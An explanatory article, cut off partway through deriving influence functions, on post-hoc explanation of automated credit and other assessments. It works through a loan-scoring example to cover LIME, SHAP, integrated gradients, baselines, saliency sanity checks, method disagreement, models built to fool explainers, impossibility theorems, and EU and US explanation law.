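# Explaining automated assessments after the fact: attribution to inputs and training data, and its effect on trust

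## What an after-the-fact explanation of an automated assessment names

Banks, hospitals, employers and public offices use statistical models to assess people and cases, such as how likely a borrower is to default, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a text breaks a rule. Many of these models are too large for anyone to read. Post-hoc attribution is a family of methods for working out what a model's output was based on after the model has produced it. Some methods identify features, which are the separate pieces of information about the case, such as an income or a pixel. Others identify training records, which are the past examples the model learned from.

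In the example used throughout, a lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.80, while the average over all applicants is 0.20. She wants to know why the model gave her that estimate.

### A loan scored at 0.80

A model here is a formula that turns features into a number. Suppose this lender's model uses only three features: payments missed in the past two years, loan repayments as a percentage of income, and yearly income in thousands of euros. The formula multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. The weights are the model's parameters. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), then converts the sum *s* into a risk between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives a risk of 0.5, and larger sums give higher risks.

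| Feature | Weight | This applicant | Product | Typical applicant | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Repayments, % of income | 0.04 | 40 | 1.6 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Income, thousand euros | −0.06 | 30 | −1.8 | 40 | −2.4 |
| Sum | | | 1.4 | | −1.4 |
| Risk of default | | | 0.80 | | 0.20 |

The weights came from training rather than being chosen by hand. Training fits the model's parameters to past cases, here ten thousand old loans whose outcomes the lender knows. It needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is −ln(*p*) when the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − *p*) when the borrower repaid, where *p* is the risk of default that the model predicted. If the model predicted a risk of 0.80 and the borrower defaulted, the loss is 0.22. If he repaid, it is 1.61.

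The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. For this model, the slope for a feature's weight on a single loan is (*p* − *y*) times the feature's value, where *y* is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Suppose a past borrower with two missed payments and a score of 0.80 repaid his loan. The slope for the missed-payments weight is 0.80 × 2 = 1.6, so a higher weight would increase the error on his loan, and his record pushes the weight down. If he had defaulted, the slope would be (0.80 − 1) × 2 = −0.4, and his record would push the weight up less strongly. Training adds the slopes over all ten thousand loans, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the total loss, and repeats. It stops when the summed slopes are close to zero, which means that the upward and downward pushes on each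 weight nearly balance.

### Which features, and which past loans

A loan applicant who asks which data was behind an assessment may want to know which facts about her mattered, or which past loans led the model to weigh those facts as it does. People often confuse these two questions. Feature attribution addresses the first by scoring each feature of her case, and training-data attribution addresses the second by scoring each past loan.

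In the table, missed payments account for most of her trouble. They add 1.6 to her sum compared with the typical applicant, while repayments and income add 0.6 each. (The comparison matters. On the raw products alone, missed payments and repayments tie at 1.6, and income appears to help her, although she earns less than the typical applicant.)

None of this depends on where the weight of 0.8 came from. Suppose that 400 of the ten thousand loans came from another lender, whose staff recorded missed payments only for borrowers who later defaulted, so that in those records a missed payment looks like a sure sign of default. If the lender removed them and retrained, the weight might fall to 0.2, and with the other weights unchanged the applicant's risk would fall from 0.80 to 0.55. The original score can be correctly attributed both to the two missed payments, which are an input, and to the badly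 kept loan records, which are training data. Somebody given only the feature explanation would have no hint of the problem with the records.

Two lenders with no customers in common could arrive at the same three weights. Every feature attribution would then agree, but their lists of responsible loans would have no records in common. An influential loan also doesn't have to resemble the applicant's. For example, this model gives a risk of 0.55 to a past borrower with an income of 90,000 euros, repayments at 20% of it and six missed payments. If he repaid, the slope for the missed-payments weight on his loan is 0.55 × 6 = 3.3, about double the slope computed above, although he and the applicant have little in common.

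The remedies also differ. If one of the applicant's missed payments is a clerical error, she can have it corrected, which lowers her risk to 0.65. She can do nothing about the 400 loans, which she has no reason to suspect exist. Only the lender, or an auditor with access to the training data, could find them. The most direct way to find them is to retrain the model without a record and measure how the output changes. Researchers call this change the leave-one-out effect. Influence functions, discussed later, are formulas for estimating it without retraining.

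### Reading the model or explaining it afterwards

When a model has only three weights, a table of them explains its output, and readers can check the arithmetic by hand. A commercial scoring model may combine hundreds of features through thousands of decision trees, and a neural network that reads scans has millions of parameters, none of which means anything by itself. To produce a post-hoc explanation of such a model, an analyst varies the finished model's inputs or computes its gradients, then condenses the findings into a short list of scores. The best-known method, Shapley values, divides the model's output among its features.

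In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models that people can read from the start instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. Her central argument is that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would be the same function, so a lender could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

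Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way, which a linear model cannot capture, so the weight on race could be an artefact of ProPublica's model. She also disputed that readable models are less accurate. A list of three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain a black-box model of credit risk, and her team entered a readable model that was about as accurate.

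Defenders of post-hoc methods usually answer that her evidence comes from tables of meaningful features, where readable models do well, and that no short list of rules over raw pixels or words performs nearly as well as a neural network. They add that the person who needs the explanation, such as an auditor or a rejected applicant, often did not choose the model and has to take the system as it is. The logical point is also weaker against some explanations than others. It applies to those that imitate the model with a simpler one, but a list of feature scores is a narrower claim and can be correct while leaving a great deal out.

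Rudin is probably right about the loan example, since credit data are the kind of table on which her models perform well. But a readable model, like an unreadable one, doesn't show which records produced its weights. The three-weight table is as readable as a model can be, and nothing in it reveals the 400 bad loans.

### Faithfulness, trust and reliance

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model does. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible. Suppose a larger version of the lender's model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, but the explanation lists her income and missed payments. A loan officer would find that list sensible, even though it would be false. Because the officer cannot see inside the model, she has no direct way to notice the error. The explanations people like best are not necessarily the ones that match the model best.

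Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person acts on the system's output, such as whether an officer who sees a recommendation to refuse then refuses, and researchers measure it from decisions. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, an officer with forty files on her desk may distrust the model but still follow it every time.

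More trust or reliance is not good in itself, since the advice may be wrong. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and over-reliance means following wrong advice. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns organisations about both over-reliance, which it calls automation bias, and the opposite error of rejecting right advice, which it calls automation-distrust bias. Both errors lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a model makes ten recommendations and two are wrong. An officer who accepts all ten over-relies twice and gets eight decisions right. A colleague who rejects the two wrong ones along with three right ones never over-relies, but gets only seven decisions right.

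### What the law requires a lender to name

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to access the data that organisations hold on them. Where a decision with legal or similarly serious effects is fully automated, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed for years whether that amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does.

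A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it supplied showed her with very good credit standing, which did not fit the decision. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that she should get the formula, her value on each factor, the intervals behind those values, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the explanation.

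The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a form that she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The word "actually" comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, and the Court applied it that way when it held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the real result came about if the real profiling differed from the account that CK received. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, a company could tell the applicant at 0.80 that the risk would have been 0.45 with no missed payments.

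All of this concerns features, and the judgment does not mention training records. It does require a company to hand other people's personal data to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The data at issue were other customers' scores, but past loans are also other people's data, so a request for them would presumably be handled the same way.

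The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human acts on a model's output. *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which, as the leasing trade body Leaseurope notes, include credit scoring of individuals but not fraud detection. It applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. Article 86 also does not mention training records.

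It is unclear whether Article 86 already binds lenders. In a consumer manual, Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the start date as 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus does not change in this respect, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Since Article 86 covers high-risk systems, it has little to apply to until those rules take effect. The Omnibus also keeps a grace period for older systems. A scoring model in service before the December 2027 date comes under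 the high-risk regime only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

US law is older and more concrete. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender who refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons. The lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders generally list four reasons at most, often taken from standard codes such as "card balances too high compared with credit limits". For the applicant here, the notice would list her missed payments and perhaps her repayments. The lender could comply fully without knowing which past loans had influenced the model.

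So none of the three regimes requires anyone to name training records. Guidance from the ICO, which predates the UK's 2025 changes to its rules on automated decisions, comes closest. It lists six types of explanation, one of which, the "data explanation", covers both the data used in a particular decision and the data used to train and test the model. Under the guidance, an organisation should clarify the input data and their sources for the individual decision. For the training data, it should describe in general terms what it collected and from where, how it checked quality and what it did about bias. Information about the inputs is meant to help a person challenge a decision, while the account of how the organisation handled its training data is meant to provide reassurance.

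## Attributing a decision to the features of the case

The legal duties described above concern the features of the case. A lender with a three-weight formula can read them off a table, but in this example the lender has replaced the formula with a model too large to read. The new model uses only two features, yearly income and missed payments, to keep the arithmetic short. It gives the applicant the same risk of 0.80, and the average over all applicants is still 0.20.

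An analyst who cannot inspect the model's internals can still run it with a feature hidden, by filling in other applicants' values for that feature and averaging the outputs. Doing this for every combination of features gives four numbers.

| Features kept at the applicant's values | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.35 |
| Missed payments | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 |

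Income alone adds 0.15 and missed payments alone add 0.30, but together they add 0.60. The remaining 0.15 comes from the combination, because in this model a low income raises the risk more for someone who has also missed payments. That 0.15 belongs to neither feature in particular. Any method that gives each feature one score has to divide it, and much of the difference between methods is in how they divide it.

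### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A model can be very complicated overall and still be close to a straight line in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME fits a small linear model there and presents its weights as the explanation. An analyst proceeds in four steps:

1. She describes the case as a row of on/off switches. A switch might stand for a word that is present or deleted, or for a patch of an image that is visible or greyed out.
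2. She turns off random subsets of the switches and records the model's output *f*(*z*) for each perturbed case *z*.
3. She weights each perturbed case by its closeness to the original *x*, using π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²), where *D* is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. She fits a linear model *g* with a limited number of non-zero weights, choosing the one that minimises the sum of π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))².

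The loan example has only four possible perturbed cases, the rows of the table. Suppose the unaltered case has a weight of 1, the cases with one feature hidden 0.5, and the case with both hidden 0.25. The best-fitting line then gives income a score of 0.25 and missed payments 0.40. These add up to 0.65, although the risk rose by only 0.60, and the line puts the applicant's risk at 0.78 instead of 0.80. With a smaller σ, which makes the weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the scores for the same model and applicant become 0.29 and 0.44.

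With more features, the analyst can only sample the perturbed cases, so two runs on one applicant may give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. If the model curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Some behaviour also cannot be expressed in the chosen switches. For example, a model may label sepia-toned photographs "retro", but no patch of the picture is responsible for the tone. They suggested measuring how well the line fits the perturbed cases and showing users the result.

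LIME can still expose a bad model whose accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held out from training. For one post, the words LIME ranked as most important included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

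### Shapley values and SHAP

In cooperative game theory, the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the change in predicted risk. The analyst reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the predicted risk, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

The applicant's two features can be added in two orders. If income comes first, it adds 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, and missed payments then add 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. If missed payments come first, they add 0.30, and income then adds 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. On average, income gets (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225 and missed payments get (0.45 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.375. The two scores add up to 0.60, and each includes half of the 0.15 that came from the combination.

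The general formula for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of features, *v*(*S*) is the predicted risk when only the features in *S* are known, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. (The same rule can divide credit among training records, which a later section takes up.)

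Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a family of methods on this formula and named it SHAP. They considered all explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, a class that includes LIME, and showed that only the Shapley values meet three conditions. Local accuracy requires the scores and the starting value to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires an absent feature to score zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are.

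Their theorem explains the odd total of 0.65 above, since LIME's usual weights do not guarantee local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that do, and LIME with these weights is called Kernel SHAP. A perturbed case with *k* of *n* switches on gets the weight (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) · *k* · (*n* − *k*)], where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* switches. The weight is infinite when all switches are off or all are on, which forces the line through 0.20 and 0.80. The best line under that constraint has coefficients of 0.225 and 0.375.

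Twenty features give about a million sets, so software generally estimates SHAP values from a sample or uses the structure of the model. The values are easy to compute for a linear model with independent features, because each one is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The differences between the two applicants in the earlier three-weight table are therefore SHAP values for the sum, if the typical applicant is also the average one.

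### Integrated gradients

An analyst can also learn more from a neural network's slopes, or gradients, than from its outputs alone. These slopes show how the output changes with each feature, not how the loss changes with each weight, as in training. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pointed out that the slope at the case itself can mislead. In their example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient explanation attributes none of the output to the input, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

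Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along the straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the case *x*, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travelled:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over half the distance and 0 over the rest, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct one.

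For the original three-weight formula, integrated gradients attribute about 0.345 to missed payments and about 0.13 each to repayments and income, with the typical applicant as the baseline. Together, these amounts account for the rise from 0.20 to 0.80.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the formula with axioms because they had found no experiment that could separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, and a feature that the function ignores should get zero. The linearity axiom says that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores should be the same weighted sum of theirs. They argued that only methods that add up slopes along some path from the baseline to the case satisfy these conditions and completeness, and that among single paths, only the straight line always treats interchangeable features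 equally.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derived the same formula from other sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that this strengthens the case for the formula, but objects that each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. These restrictions matter because the Shapley value satisfies the same axioms but averages over many paths, each of which changes one feature at a time.

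Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide credit quite differently. Suppose a lender caps a loan at the smaller of two limits, one based on income and one on collateral. Both limits start at 0, and the applicant's income limit is 1 and collateral limit is 3. Integrated gradients credit the whole loan to income, the lower limit. The Shapley value credits half to each limit, because the loan stays at zero until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example in abstract form, conceded that preferring one result to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

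### The comparison behind every score

All three methods explain a difference, so the scores depend on what the analyst compares the case with. The table below gives the applicant's Shapley values from the two-feature model for three comparison groups, assuming that income and missed payments are unrelated among applicants.

| Comparison group | Average risk in the group | Income | Missed payments |
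|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| Applicants with her income | 0.35 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Applicants with two missed payments | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

Each row is correct. Among people who earn what she earns, income cannot explain her higher risk. But a lender that reports only the scores could remove either feature from the explanation by choosing the comparison group.

The choice of baseline can even change the sign of an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. If a lender followed this advice by setting all three features of the original formula to zero, the baseline risk would be 0.50. The attribution would stay at 0.345 for missed payments, rise from 0.13 to 0.345 for repayments, and fall from 0.13 to −0.39 for income. The applicant's low income would then appear to help her, because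 she is being compared with somebody who earns nothing. An income of zero still conveys information, and credit data probably have no equivalent of the black image.

Another, less visible choice is how to fill in the hidden features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a conditional expectation, so the hidden values come from applicants who share the known ones. To make computation easier, they then suggest treating the features as independent and filling in the hidden ones from all applicants. For example, a model might use only missed payments, in a population where everyone with a missed payment also has an overdraft and nobody else does. The average predicted risk is 0.20, and it is 0.50 for people with missed payments. For an applicant with both, the conditional version splits the 0.30 difference equally, giving each feature 0.15, because knowing about either one is equally informative.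 The independent version gives missed payments the full 0.30 and the overdraft nothing.

The second answer is the one faithful to what the model computes. However, to get it, the analyst has to run the model on hypothetical people who have missed payments but no overdraft. No such people exist, so the training data included none, and the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

### Testing explanations on a scrambled model

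None of these axioms guarantees that the picture a user sees will depend noticeably on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test of this for saliency maps, which are feature attributions that give each pixel of an image a score. They computed maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, and computed the maps again. If the maps hardly changed, the method could not be explaining anything the network had learned.

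The main version of the test scrambled a network's layers one after another, starting from the output. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large image classifier. Another test trained smaller networks on handwritten digits and clothing pictures with all the labels shuffled. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. If an explanation looked the same for one of these networks as for a properly trained one, it could not reflect any relation between images and labels.

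Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights coarse regions using slopes from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues noted that these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which processes images without a model. People find the maps convincing because they expect the evidence for a bird to be at its outline.

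With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after many layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores were not preserved. An earlier, shorter version of the study by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had compared maps after dropping the signs. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity between maps made before and after randomization to this choice and to the black background of the digit images. Nearly 80% of the pixels in such an image are black. With a black baseline, all of them score exactly zero for any network, which pushes the rank correlation between two maps towards 1.

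When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what two random sets of slopes produce when each is multiplied by the same image. With the signs restored, it fell to zero. Their numbers were right, and the later paper reports signed results too. But the method includes multiplying by the image, which keeps the bird visible, so an analyst who judges the map by eye may not notice that the signs have become meaningless. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that multiplying by the input carries its structure into the map, and found that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

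In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticized the choice of tasks. An image of a digit contains nothing else, so a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of the digit, which would be correct. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks had to differ. In one, a network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these pairs, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network and only the relevant one for the trained network, so it passed the test. Plain gradients also passed. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the original failure might be an artefact of the tasks, and that a carefully run test might be too weak to choose between methods.

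Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more damaging objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They noticed that guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test but well on occlusion tests, which blur the highest-scoring parts of an image and measure how far the model's output falls. On occlusion tests it clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, as did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output into shares and passes them back through the network. Binder and colleagues gave two reasons for the conflict between the tests.

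One problem with the test is that noise passes it. A common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, contains the factor (2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*), where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and *C* is a constant. Two unrelated patterns of noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to the minimum. A method that drew a new random picture each time would therefore do extremely well. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which improves their results on the test whether or not they are faithful.

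The other reason is that scrambling the weights from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after scrambling, so some similarity between the two maps is correct.

Researchers still use the randomisation test but claim less for it. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it as one measure of fidelity among many. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains a weather model, reports that its maps collapsed once every part of the network was random, but says that passing is necessary and does not establish scientific validity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still randomises networks layer by layer but leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. It also shows that LIME and Kernel SHAP easily pass the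 test under complete randomisation. The fully random network's output no longer depended on which patches were visible, so both methods returned a flat map.

The result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of an image network and compared the maps from one method, SplitLRP, before and after. The maps were practically identical by rank correlation (about 1.00) but clearly different by SSIM (about 0.45 to 0.56). In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps built into a medical-image model still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals after full randomisation, which looks like a failure. But the top-scoring tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, hardly more than the 0.10 expected by chance. Failing the test is therefore a reason to investigate a method rather than discard it, and passing is weak evidence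 that the highlighted pixels are the right ones.

### Different methods, different reasons

An organisation that runs several attribution methods on one decision has to deal with conflicting lists of features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They counted methods as disagreeing if the top features, their order or their signs differed. One recalled a refused loan for which one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against it.

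Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. If SHAP's top three features for an applicant are, in order, missed payments, income and card balances, and LIME's are missed payments, account age and income, their feature agreement for *k* = 3 is 2/3. Rank agreement, which also requires the same position in the list, is 1/3. Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across types of data and model.

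They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Newer methods still disagree. For one retinal scan in *qZACH-ViT*, gradient and occlusion methods concentrated their scores on a narrow lower region while other methods spread theirs widely, although all were explaining the same prediction.

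Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the example of the two loan limits, integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree completely because they divide the effect of a combination by different rules. But an applicant receives only the list of features and isn't told which rule produced it. A lender required to state the principal reasons for a refusal could therefore send whichever of two defensible lists is more convenient.

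### Hiding a biased rule

A dishonest lender can go further and design the model to mislead the explanation method. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). LIME and SHAP run the model on perturbed cases, many of which do not resemble real applicants. They may combine one applicant's income with another's repayments, or fill in values as though the features were unrelated. A classifier can learn to tell these cases from genuine ones.

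The lender therefore builds a model from three parts: a biased rule, a harmless rule and the detector. If the detector classifies a case as genuine, the model applies the biased rule, which might refuse everyone from certain postcodes. Otherwise it applies the harmless rule, which might use only income. Every real applicant gets the biased decision. A regulator who runs LIME or SHAP mostly triggers the harmless rule, so the explanation ranks income first and doesn't show postcode.

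The scores are computed correctly, but they describe how the model behaves on the cases the regulator fed it, which in this model differs from how it treats applicants. The same gap existed in the overdraft example, where the analyst had to query people who could not exist. Slack and colleagues used it to hide how the model treats applicants. *SHLIME* (2025) aims to defeat this attack in the same setting, where customers and regulators can query the model but not inspect its workings.

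Realistic perturbed cases should be harder for the detector to distinguish from real ones. An auditor can also avoid perturbation and examine the lender's past decisions, because the disguised model is fully biased on those. If applicants from two postcodes had similar incomes and payment records but received very different decisions, the detector could not have hidden the difference. This comparison requires enough similar applicants and access to the lender's files, which outsiders rarely have.

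### What complete and linear scores cannot settle

An applicant may draw the wrong conclusion from a correct attribution score, even when the lender is honest and the comparison group is agreed. If income contributed 0.60 to her risk, she will naturally assume that earning a little more would lower it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences are sometimes no better than guessing.

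The theorem requires the attribution method to be complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the comparison value, and linear in the sense of the axiom above. It also requires a moderately rich class of models, in which a model's outputs can change near a case without changing elsewhere, as a neural network's can. SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. LIME's scores added up to 0.65 instead of 0.60, so it is not complete and the theorem does not cover it.

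The difficulty arises even when income is the only feature. Two models might both assign a risk of 0.80 to an applicant who earns 30,000 euros and 0.20 to one who earns 40,000. In the first model, risk falls evenly between those incomes. In the second, it rises to 0.90 at 32,000 before dropping. When the lower earner is compared with the higher earner, completeness requires a score of 0.60 for income in both models. Yet a raise of 2,000 euros would cut the lower earner's risk to 0.68 under the first model and increase it to 0.90 under the second.

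Linearity extends this to models with hundreds of features. We can add to any such model a component that depends only on income, equals zero at both 30,000 and 40,000, and has any slope we choose at 30,000. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give this component a score of zero for every feature when the second applicant is the baseline. The combined model therefore has the same scores as the original, even though its response to a small raise may have reversed.

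A reader who sees only the scores must respond to both models the same way. If her rule correctly flags 80% of the models in which a raise would hurt, there are models in which a raise would help that it wrongly flags just as often. Bilodeau and colleagues proved results of this kind for several uses of attribution, including describing how a model behaves near a case, finding features it uses spuriously, and advising people on how to change an outcome.

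This theorem concerns the worst case. It does not show that real credit models have such bumps, and for straight-line models the scores do determine the slopes. A lender could also constrain its model so that predicted risk never rises with income, but then everyone would know the direction of the effect without computing any attribution. For a large model without such constraints, the theorem means that an applicant's SHAP values alone cannot justify advice to her.

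The solution is to decide what one wants to know and test it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once the task is concrete, running the model repeatedly can work better than much more elaborate attribution methods. To find out whether a raise would help, an analyst can keep the applicant's other features fixed and run the model at incomes of 31,000, 32,000 and so on up to 35,000. These five queries give the model's output at each of those incomes, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a baseline. The what-if answer that the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires this kind of calculation. Each answer covers only the change that somebody thought to test, so a list of attribution scores can still be useful for deciding which features to vary.

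## Influence functions: estimating the effect of removing a training record

Changing a feature and rerunning the model takes a fraction of a second, but the same kind of experiment on the training data is much slower. To measure one past loan's leave-one-out effect on the applicant's risk score of 0.80, the lender has to retrain the model without that loan. If her score is then 0.79, the effect is −0.01.

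Ranking all ten thousand loans this way takes ten thousand training runs, or almost fourteen months at an hour per run. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing each loan without retraining the lender's existing model. Statisticians devised them in the 1970s to study how much an estimate depends on individual observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

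### From a small change in weight to a removed record

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over *n* records:

*R*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*zᵢ*, θ)

Here *zᵢ* is the *i*-th record, with its features and outcome, *L*(*zᵢ*, θ) is the model's loss on it, and θ̂ denotes the parameters that minimise *R*(θ). Koh and Liang give one record *z* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises *R*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ), and calculate how far the minimum moves. Setting ε = −1/*n* cancels the record's share of the average, which is equivalent to deleting it.

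1. At the new minimum the slopes balance, so ∇*R*(θ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient.
2. Let Δ be the distance from the old minimum to the new one. The gradient of *R* is zero at the old minimum, and a short distance away it is roughly *H*Δ, where *H* is the rate at which the slopes change.
3. Over such a short distance the record's own gradient hardly changes. The balance becomes *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
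4. Setting ε = −1/*n* gives the effect of deleting the record on the parameters: Δ ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
5. To get from the parameters to an output *f*, such as the applicant's risk, multiply by the slopes of that output. The estimated change is (1/*n*) ∇*f*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), where ᵀ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up.

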